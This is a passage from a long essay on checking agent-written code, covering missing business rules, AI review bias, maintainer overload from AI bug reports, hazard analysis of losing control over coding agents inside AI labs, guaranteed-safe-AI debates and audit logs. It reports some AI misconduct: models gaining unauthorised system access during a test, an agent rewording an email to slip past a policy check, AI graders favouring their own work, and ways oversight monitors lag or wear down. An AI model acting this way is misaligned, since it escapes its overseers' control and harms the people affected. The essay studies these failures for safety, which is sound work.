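Comparing a specification with the request cannot reveal a rule that is missing from both, like the company's thirty-day renewal period. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was rewriting an old business system. The agent carried over the rules written as explicit checks in the old code, but missed some that depended on optional parameters or settings. One of the missed rules stopped users from deleting certain codes and depended partly on a value that the program loaded from the database at startup. The study recommends telling the agent about important restrictions explicitly, but people can do this only for the rules they remember.

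An agent can also search for rules before it starts. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's stated rules and infers others from patterns in its code. For each rule, RepoNorm records the required behaviour, the files it applies to, the condition that triggers it and any exception, then checks the rule against evidence in the project. This might uncover the thirty-day period if the renewal code mentions it. But a pattern in the code shows what a project does, which may be a mistake, and some rules leave no trace in the code.

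People discover other rules only when someone sees a wrong result. Suppose a member returns twelve days after expiry and finds their settings gone. The company could add this case as a test, but a function that deletes settings after fourteen days would pass even if the company wanted to keep them longer. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose that a person with authority approve both the corrected result and the general rule behind it. The agent then adds the rule to a document called a sketch, which describes the program's policies, and changes the code. If the sketch already contained the right rule, the team repairs only the code. The team records every approved case and turns selected ones into tests that all later versions must pass. A person or model separately compares the program's results with the sketch.

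Castle and Rubeck tried this on a small invented application with GPT-5.4-mini. Eight of 14 cases exposed a missing or mistaken rule. They then compared three versions of the program, all of which passed those eight cases. On 21 held-out cases, the version built from the raw examples passed 14, the one repaired throughout passed 16, and the one rebuilt from the sketch passed 17. They used one model and one order of cases, so a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

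Ma and colleagues do something similar with formal specifications. When an auditor found a wrong program that met a specification, they revised the specification and kept the program as a permanent test case. Someone still has to establish that the program is wrong. In the Django deletion task, one program written to defeat the specification met it by clearing the identifier before the deletion and restoring it if the database refused the deletion. The program also passed all the hidden tests, because it was a correct solution that performed the steps in a different order. A specification that rejected it would have been too strict.

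## Review by people and by other AI models

Reviewers often notice when a specification leaves out a rule. In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before the project accepts it. Tests and proofs check the change against a specification, but a reviewer can also ask whether the specification is right. For the membership-deletion function, a colleague who answers customers' emails might remember that lapsed members have thirty days to renew.

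Sometimes the goal itself is wrong. Tim Saucer, who contributes to the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* (2026) that he frequently has to correct agents that have solved the wrong problem. The mistake may already be in the issue, the written description of the problem, especially if an agent wrote it. Saucer has agents write issues for follow-up work, but doesn't trust those issues when he comes back to them later.

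A reviewer also looks at how a change fits the rest of the program. Before de Icaza reads a patch line by line, he runs review agents from two companies on it. They routinely find design flaws, rare side effects and changes that would break other people's programs, which would take him hours to trace by hand. Somebody will also have to maintain the code for years, so a patch that works today can still not be worth accepting. This is one reason METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests.

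### How many faults a reviewer finds

A reviewer's usefulness depends on the share of faulty changes it flags and the share of sound changes it flags by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and a reviewer flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It correctly flags 40 changes, wrongly flags 95, and misses ten faulty ones. If only five of the 1,000 changes are faulty, it correctly flags four and wrongly flags about 100. A reviewer that is valuable on risky code can therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful where faults are rare.

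To measure these rates, researchers need changes whose faults they already know. They can plant the faults, as Sion and April did, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in real pull requests. If researchers use the human reviewers' comments as the answer key, they will count a real fault that only the AI reviewer found as a false alarm. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents an open benchmark of representative GitHub pull requests that draws its answer key from several sources, which should reduce this problem.

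Human reviewers' standards also vary: the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected some human-written ones that their projects had already merged. AI reviewers would probably score lower on ordinary code review than they did on the short formal specifications that Amster and colleagues tested. A single detection rate for all agent-written code would not mean much, because a reviewer that spots memory faults well may never notice a missing business rule.

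AI scanners are far more likely to raise false alarms in languages such as C and C++, according to Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, as CyberScoop reports. These languages allow memory faults that others rule out, so there are more possible flaws for a scanner to flag. The tools also tend to give users what they ask for, even when it isn't there, so a request for security flaws may produce a report full of speculation that a person then has to investigate.

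### The load on open-source maintainers

Many of these reports go to volunteers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate by Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and many of the senders can't answer questions about the flaws they reported.

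The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people for finding security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), they ended the payments and stopped accepting reports through HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, hoped this would remove the incentive to send AI-generated junk, and believed the best researchers would report flaws anyway. A month later, the project returned to using HackerOne.

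Some maintainers say the quality of AI contributions has improved. De Icaza recalls that early AI fixes hid a symptom without fixing its cause. Over the past year, he writes, they have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right, and he is grateful for them because each one shows him a problem that a real user had. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers used to receive mostly junk from language models and now receive high-quality bug reports. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells a language model, but de Icaza has no obvious reason to overstate the quality of the patches he receives.

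Better contributions still take time to review. Saucer once received three AI-written pull requests for the same problem in a day, and even if all three had been correct, DataFusion needed only one. He could have given the issue to an agent himself, so a contributor who adds no judgement does not save him any work. The number of genuine security flaws is rising too. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, reports that the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities added 88,601 entries in 2026 up to 29 October, 125% more than by the same date in 2025.

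Open-source projects have little money for the extra work of reviewing AI contributions. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper written for the Association for Computing Machinery. According to the paper, AI contributions may get better, but a person still has to assess them. The paper also reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts DataFusion, took in about $2.4 million in 2024, and that many projects have no reliable income.

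GitHub has given maintainers ways to turn contributors away. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), which GitHub published in February, describes a setting that temporarily limits what certain users can do in a project. GitHub has since added limits on pull requests, with exemptions. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes Nicholas Tindle, who maintains the agent software AutoGPT, as saying he is much more willing to look at a pull request when the sender hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones.

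Such a limit also stops newcomers who have done careful work, because it applies to the sender regardless of the code. The same article describes a study of 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI junk. Maintainers closed about 98% of them without merging, most often without giving a reason. Since they had already flagged these requests, we can't tell from the high share whether they judged the code correctly. Rejecting a patch because it fails to build or is a duplicate would be fairer than rejecting it because of who sent it, and a program can check the build without taking up anyone's time. But maintainers have to read a patch to find out whether it solves the right problem, and the limits exist to save them that reading.

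Rules about how people write code have a similar drawback. De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small fix that his team had already used in production. He disclosed that he had worked with AI, and the project rejected the fix under its rules. He argues that such rules punish honest contributors, while others learn not to disclose their use of AI.

### Checking findings before maintainers see them

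In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft had their own staff do the first review, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed that each problem was real and worked out how to fix it. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a new release.

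A maintainer of the image-editing software ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour. At half an hour each, even 2,000 unfiltered findings would have taken 1,000 hours. The pilot moved most of that work from volunteers to paid staff, which can continue only while somebody pays them. Human review also limits Anthropic, whose models found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

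By November, 44 of the 99 reported flaws were still unfixed, but this doesn't mean the reports were wrong. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on how much time the maintainers have.

### Research with and without a clear measure

Agents also produce research, which somebody has to review. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an experiment on ten ways models misbehave, such as by deceiving or flattering users. Public benchmarks already measured each of these failures. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on small open models, looked at the scores and tried again.

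The agents reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because it compares their best ideas, found by repeated testing, with the average human idea. But the methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. If the agents had only learned to satisfy the benchmarks they could see, the improvement should have disappeared on the others.

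Choosing what to research is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that researcher preferred 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

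Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the standard error of a guesser's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was at the upper edge of that range. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached about 60% a little under half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although they were instructed not to.

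The human figure is also uncertain, by about nine points either way, because it rests on 85 pairs. A stricter method gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs. The gap between people and the best model is probably real, but the true margins of error are larger than these calculations suggest because many pairs share a proposal.

Being generally capable doesn't seem to make a model good at this kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on TASTE, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. However, the benchmark has too few pairs to rank models reliably.

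*TASTE* also shows that the human standard is weak. Before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, but more often they expected different experimental results or cared about different things. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for either people or models to form a considered opinion.

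The two experiments suggest that agents can already do useful research when people have a measure they trust, and that the remaining difficulty is deciding what to measure and whether the result matters. Reading the agents' work afterwards does not easily replace such a measure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled pull requests, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. The score the agents were raising also often did not measure what the task was meant to achieve.

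### Bias and shared mistakes

A second AI model could read those pull requests faster, but models tend to favour their own work. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater ability did not reduce this bias and could increase it.

The bias does the most harm when the model's own work is worse than the alternative. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's jobs and holds them to the standards it sets for people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met those standards. A company that let a biased model choose between an employee's report and the model's own would sometimes end up with the worse one.

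When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals in TASTE, some models changed their stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. TASTE wasn't designed to show whether models are also biased towards their own work, since one model wrote all the proposals.

Even an impartial reviewer will approve a wrong patch if it misreads the task in the same way as the patch's author. Two models from the same family are more likely to misread a task in the same way because they share training data and methods. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about safety research. Many separate results may support the conclusion that a system is safe, but if the agents that produced them share weights and data, the results can all be wrong for the same reason. People who treat the results as independent will be too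 confident, even if no agent meant to mislead anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors but do not measure how common they are, and they note that human researchers share biases too. Choosing a reviewer from another company should stop a model from judging its own work, but it may not prevent shared mistakes. It brought no further improvement in Sion and April's small experiment. A second approval adds little if both reviewers tend to miss the same things, as the earlier calculation of shared blind spots showed.

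### When to rely on an AI reviewer

The best argument for AI review is that the alternative is often no review. Most of the agent-written pull requests in the study of popular projects had no recorded human review, and an AI reviewer can read all of them for far less than a person's time would cost. It also applies the same instructions to the thousandth change as to the first. Its judgements can still be inconsistent, since swapping the order of two proposals can change the result, but running the comparison in both orders at least reveals the problem.

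AI review doesn't seem to have reduced maintainers' workload so far. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Tunc (2026) studied what happened when GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in 2025. Maintainers who adopted it handled human contributions faster but took longer to review and merge those from bots. Projects also received many more pull requests at first. Human contributions later declined, while the increase from bots lasted. Coding agents spread quickly that year, so it is hard to tell how much of that increase the reviewer caused.

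Developers in companies report something similar. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), also AI-generated, describes Kaia Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. The developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests. This is only a correlation, and developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use AI. The measures developers rated most helpful all came before a human reviewer opened the pull request.

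An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approvals. When it objects, it can name a line of code or an input that causes a failure, and somebody can check whether it is right. A mistaken objection wastes time but doesn't let a fault through. An approval gives nobody anything to check, so bias and shared mistakes pass unnoticed. It therefore makes sense to let AI reviewers raise objections to any change, and to have the author deal with them before a maintainer looks at the change. Approval by AI alone is easier to justify for a small change that the project can quickly undo than for one whose purpose is still in dispute.

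## Why correct contributions can still be unsafe

Even if tests, proofs and reviews ensured that a company accepted only correct contributions, its system could still cause serious harm. The deletion function in the first section was correct, but a faulty clock caused it to empty the database. Reading the function's code more closely would not have revealed the danger, which came from outside it.

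Safety engineers traditionally look for parts that might break. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes another approach, now common in aviation and other high-risk industries. It defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. For the membership company, the hazard is that one job can destroy both the records and their only good backup. The system can stay in this state for years while every part works as intended, until the clock fails.

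In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models' cybersecurity safeguards had been deliberately switched off for a test, and a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. Switching off the safeguards is reasonable in a sealed environment, but this one wasn't sealed. That combination does not fully explain the incidents, because Anthropic also blames the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration was also a faulty part, and hazards are harder to notice when no part has failed.

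### Two acceptable changes that remove a safeguard

Suppose that after the clock fault, the company limits the job to 500 deletions a night. The function stops after 500, and the database separately rejects any further deletions from the job.

An agent that is simplifying the function removes its limit, and explains that the database already has one. On the same day, another agent is speeding up the database. It removes the database's limit, and explains that the function already has one. Both explanations are true of the code that the agents read. The changes are in different files, so they merge without conflict. Now the clock jumps ahead again, and 20,000 memberships appear to have expired:

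| Version | Limit in the function | Limit in the database | Users deleted that night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Yes | Yes | 500 |
| First change only | No | Yes | 500 |
| Second change only | Yes | No | 500 |
| Both changes | No | No | 20,000 |

The safeguard works as long as at least one limit remains. Each change alone leaves a limit in place, so a reviewer who approves them separately judges each one correctly. A test that sets the clock forward and counts the deletions would pass with either change alone but fail once both are merged.

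Human programmers can make the same mistake, but agents produce more changes at once. If 100 changes are waiting for review, they form $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ pairs, and some problems appear only when three changes are combined. Nobody can review all the combinations. Stating the safeguard as a requirement on the whole system and checking it after every merge is more practical, but this protects only the safeguards that somebody has thought to write down.

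Training data raises a similar problem. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that data with little effect alone can have a hidden effect when combined with other data. An auditor who approves each dataset separately therefore also needs to examine the model trained on all of them, although a hidden effect may be hard to find there too.

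### Hazards of coding agents inside AI companies

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for system-level hazards in companies that develop the most capable AI models. In their scenario, a company uses an AI agent to write and run code in its codebase, which may include the systems that train and test future models. They count it as a loss of control if people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

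The company in the scenario is a composite based on public documents from several developers. It already has many safeguards. People review the agent's code before merging it and approve unusual commands, at least some agents run in restricted environments, and automated monitors pass suspicious sessions to human auditors. The researchers analysed this company with three methods from other safety-critical industries.

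In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts start from a document that describes who controls what in a planned system and look for missing controllers, missing feedback and poor coordination. AI companies don't publish such a document, so the team compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

The public sources describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but often don't identify who is responsible for them. For example, they don't identify who can pause or restrict a model, or who keeps the list of permitted commands up to date. They do identify an officer who can approve a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but not anyone who can withdraw or narrow that use. The companies may well have people in these roles, but an outsider can't confirm it.

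In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts diagram who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In this case, a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, which both change the codebase. For each command, the analysts consider four possibilities: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or ends too soon.

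An order to shut down an agent can come after the damage is done, even if everyone judges the situation correctly. The warning may be waiting in a queue, or the approval procedure may take too long. OpenAI's monitor takes about 30 minutes to review a coding session, so if an agent could do serious damage in ten minutes, the company would need another safeguard that acts sooner.

STPA has had some success with ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which only two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged in hindsight that doing this analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

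**Safeguards that wear down.** With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts assume that each control works and consider how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to harm. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways this could happen:

- Staff grant more exceptions to access rules and remove alarms that have never caught anything, while reviewers face more and more changes. The same policies govern developers, agents, reviewers and monitors, so all the safeguards can weaken together.
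- The company switches to a new model overnight, but its monitors are still set up for the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard for judging its later work. Any consistent blind spot then becomes part of the tests that should reveal it.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with the code, and confirm what the agent says it did without judging the code independently.

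The last of these could easily affect the two changes to the deletion limit, since each comes with a reassuring explanation that is true.

None of the three methods could measure how likely or severe these hazards are, because that requires records of incidents, alarms and reviews that only the companies have. The researchers also haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. FRAM is designed for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to get around the controls, but a misaligned agent might be. Other analysts might have found different hazards, and language models suggested some of the candidate hazards.

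The study is therefore most useful as a list of things to investigate. A company could count its access exceptions and check how old they are, or measure how long it takes to respond to an alarm. It could also give half its reviewers the code without the agent's explanation and compare how many planted faults each group finds.

### The proposal to prove safety

Hazard analysis doesn't show that the list of hazards is complete. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a much stronger kind of assurance. The 17 authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. They propose to build it from three components:

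- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In the notation of the first section, the world model is an explicit version of the assumptions $W$, and the safety specification is the part of the requirement $R$ that concerns harm. Without a world model, we can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, such as which users the function deletes for a given date. A world model would let us try to prove claims about outcomes, such as that no member permanently loses their data.

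A world model can leave some things unpredicted. Suppose ours lets the clock show any date. With the deletion limit in place, we can still prove that a run deletes at most 500 users, without knowing anything about how clocks fail. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model would allow a range of actions, and the verifier would have to check the system against all of them.

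They also give a simple bound for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that we have proved safe for $n$ steps will really be safe throughout with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. The paper suggests that a system could run for a limited period and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But splitting a thousand steps into a hundred short periods helps only if people correct the model between periods, because otherwise the errors accumulate as before. Someone also has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$, and testing alone can't establish a very small one, as we saw for rare failures.

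### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular property-based testing tool Hypothesis, accepts formal verification as one part of AI safety but thinks many papers promise too much. In his view, even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

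He also considers a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, far too complex for existing verification tools. The guaranteed safe approach avoids this difficulty because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, without proving anything about the model.

Another proposal is to avoid general-purpose agents and use AI only to write verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that anyone could turn a sufficiently capable tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and then taking that action.

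Andrew Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

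He is equally sceptical of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. He argues that proving an arbitrary sequence harmless could require simulating the human body, when in 2022 simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close to the limit. Omohundro replies that they meant something much narrower, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This is far more feasible, but it leaves the board to decide which sequences are safe.

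Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof applies to the actual machine in front of them. In her published reply to the critics, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These measures would help, but they add hardware and keys to the trusted base.

Ammann also says in her reply that the approach does not guarantee complete safety and is poorly suited to chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She expects it to suit power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. A monitor would compare the real system with the world model and switch to a simpler backup controller if the two diverged. This would be useful even with a perfect proof, because the monitor would check the assumptions on which the proof depends.

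This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it concedes much of Dickson's point about complexity. In the study of coding agents, safeguards wear down largely because of what people do, such as trusting an explanation or granting an exception. A sound world model could assume that reviewers might approve any change. But then review would contribute nothing to the guarantee, which would have to rest entirely on limits that hold whatever reviewers do.

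Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An auditor can challenge a written assumption more easily than an unstated one, but a written assumption can still be false.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of the world, and so far he seems to have been right. AI agents have written formal proofs millions of lines long, but there has been no comparable advance in modelling how people or societies will respond to an AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

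The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research agency. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. The programme changed direction in November 2025 because general AI models were improving faster than expected and there was less need to train specialised ones. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. It would protect the internet connections that now link parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

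Ammann has since taken over the programme. In its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. She also expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. The programme is starting with software, where the assumptions are easiest to state, but power grids and medical devices remain on the list of later applications.

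### What people can prove now

Some narrower safety properties are already provable for real software. They suit agent-written code particularly well because proving them doesn't require a full specification of what each contribution is meant to do.

A program is memory safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. Languages such as Rust enforce most of this automatically, whoever wrote the code, which removes a large class of security flaws. However, programmers can mark sections as exempt, and the guarantee still depends on the compiler and supporting software, as the memory fault in Lean's runtime showed. A memory-safe program can also still delete the wrong users.

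Information-flow proofs can show that secrets do not leak. Suppose the company's nightly job writes a log that outside contractors can read, and the log must reveal nothing about members' private settings. If $p$ stands for the inputs that the contractors may know about, and $s$ and $s'$ for any two versions of the private settings, the requirement is

$$\text{log}(p, s) = \text{log}(p, s')$$

Changing the private settings must never change the log. A single run can't establish this, because the rule is about pairs of runs. Some programs have to break the rule in a limited way. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a password was right, so someone must decide which leaks are acceptable. The usual proofs also ignore how long a program takes, which can give away a secret.

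Access limits would have helped the membership company most. An operating system's kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can do, can stop the nightly job from writing to the backups even if the job's code is wrong. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, whose developers have proved that it enforces such limits if the hardware and setup are correct. Ammann notes that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Such proofs have historically required much more work as systems grow, though AI may now change that.

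A proof that a kernel enforces its access rules doesn't show that the rules are sensible. If somebody gives a nightly job write access to the backups to fix an urgent problem and forgets to revoke it, the kernel will correctly allow the job to overwrite the backups. Limiting an agent's access also doesn't limit what its code can do after a merge, when it may run with much wider permissions. An auditor should therefore check the permissions of the program that will run the code and find out who can change them.

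## Records of what the agent did

An auditor needs the trace to find out what an agent did, because permissions determine only what it could have done. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly full trace as containing, in chronological order, the user's request, the prompt that reached the model, any plan or reasoning, every tool call with its arguments and result, the changes that followed in the environment, and the final answer.

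An agent's finished product shows little of what the agent did to produce it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed private information. The email shows only what the agent sent. A trace could also show that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked that email, and that a person approved a reworded version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one that the agent reworded to get past the check. The email also won't show whether the agent delegated the job to a second agent that chose an outside tool.

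A trace also has to separate the calls an agent proposed from the calls that ran. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) adds that the agent chose its action from the text it had at that moment, whereas the assessor reads the completed log, which may include facts the agent never saw. An assessor who forgets this could blame the agent for ignoring a warning it never received.

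### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues write the verdict of an audit as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ the context in which it happened, $\nu$ whether it complied with a stated rule, $r$ who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection of the record against tampering. For the email, a full verdict could be that the agent sent it after one blocked attempt and an approval, that this broke the rule on private data, that responsibility runs from the employee who set the task through the agent to the email tool, and that nobody could have altered the log unnoticed. Each part depends on a different property of the system:

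| Condition | The auditor's question | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record; amount of activity missing from it |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and its discovery |
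| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | Strength of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify it |

A single measure per condition could mislead. Suppose a log lists all 20 of an agent's database calls but keeps only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct each call. It covers 100% of the actions but 20% of the detail. Similarly, a record that covers nine out of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand, depending on which phase is missing.

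Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it reaches chosen thresholds on the main measures, but they give no guidance on where to set them. Their framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as "no email leaves without approval". It does not cover "no email contains anything that could identify a customer", because checking that rule requires a judgement about what the text means.

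### When one field is missing

Suppose the membership company lets an agent delete users in bulk, but only after a manager approves the list. The log keeps four fields for each call:

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02 | `find_users` | expired before 1 June | 2,400 users |
| 14:09 | `delete_users` | the same 2,400 users | done |

Perhaps a manager approved the list at 14:05 in a chat window, or perhaps nobody did. Both histories leave exactly the same log, so no way of reading it can tell them apart. Nian and colleagues prove the general version. If a rule $\pi$ needs a certain field, and that field appears in none of the entries that could bear on the rule, then

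$$\pi(L) = \bot$$

where $L$ is the log and $\bot$ means "undecidable". As they say, this isn't a deep result. But it means that a company can store millions of entries and still be unable to show that it followed one of its own rules.

Adding a field for the approval's identification number would show whether somebody approved the action, provided the system fills it in for every approval. The approval record should also give the time, the approver and the list, since a manager may have approved a different list or approved this one too late. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends counting how often the agent has used each approval, because an agent that retries or restarts can act on one approval several times.

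Explicit approvals are almost absent from the best-known public collections of attacks on agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them and found no approvals in 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 in 483 from STAC and 2 in 571 from R-Judge. None of the three had real timestamps. The paper also tested rules such as "a payment needs an earlier approval" on AgentDojo. Because the data contained no approvals, the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

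Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, an approval number and the state before and after. But extra fields would not add evidence of approval to AgentDojo's logs, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, where agents must ask users before making changes, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain a user's permission before the change. Whether a log can show approval therefore depends as much on how people work with the agent as on the log's format.

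### What better records would take

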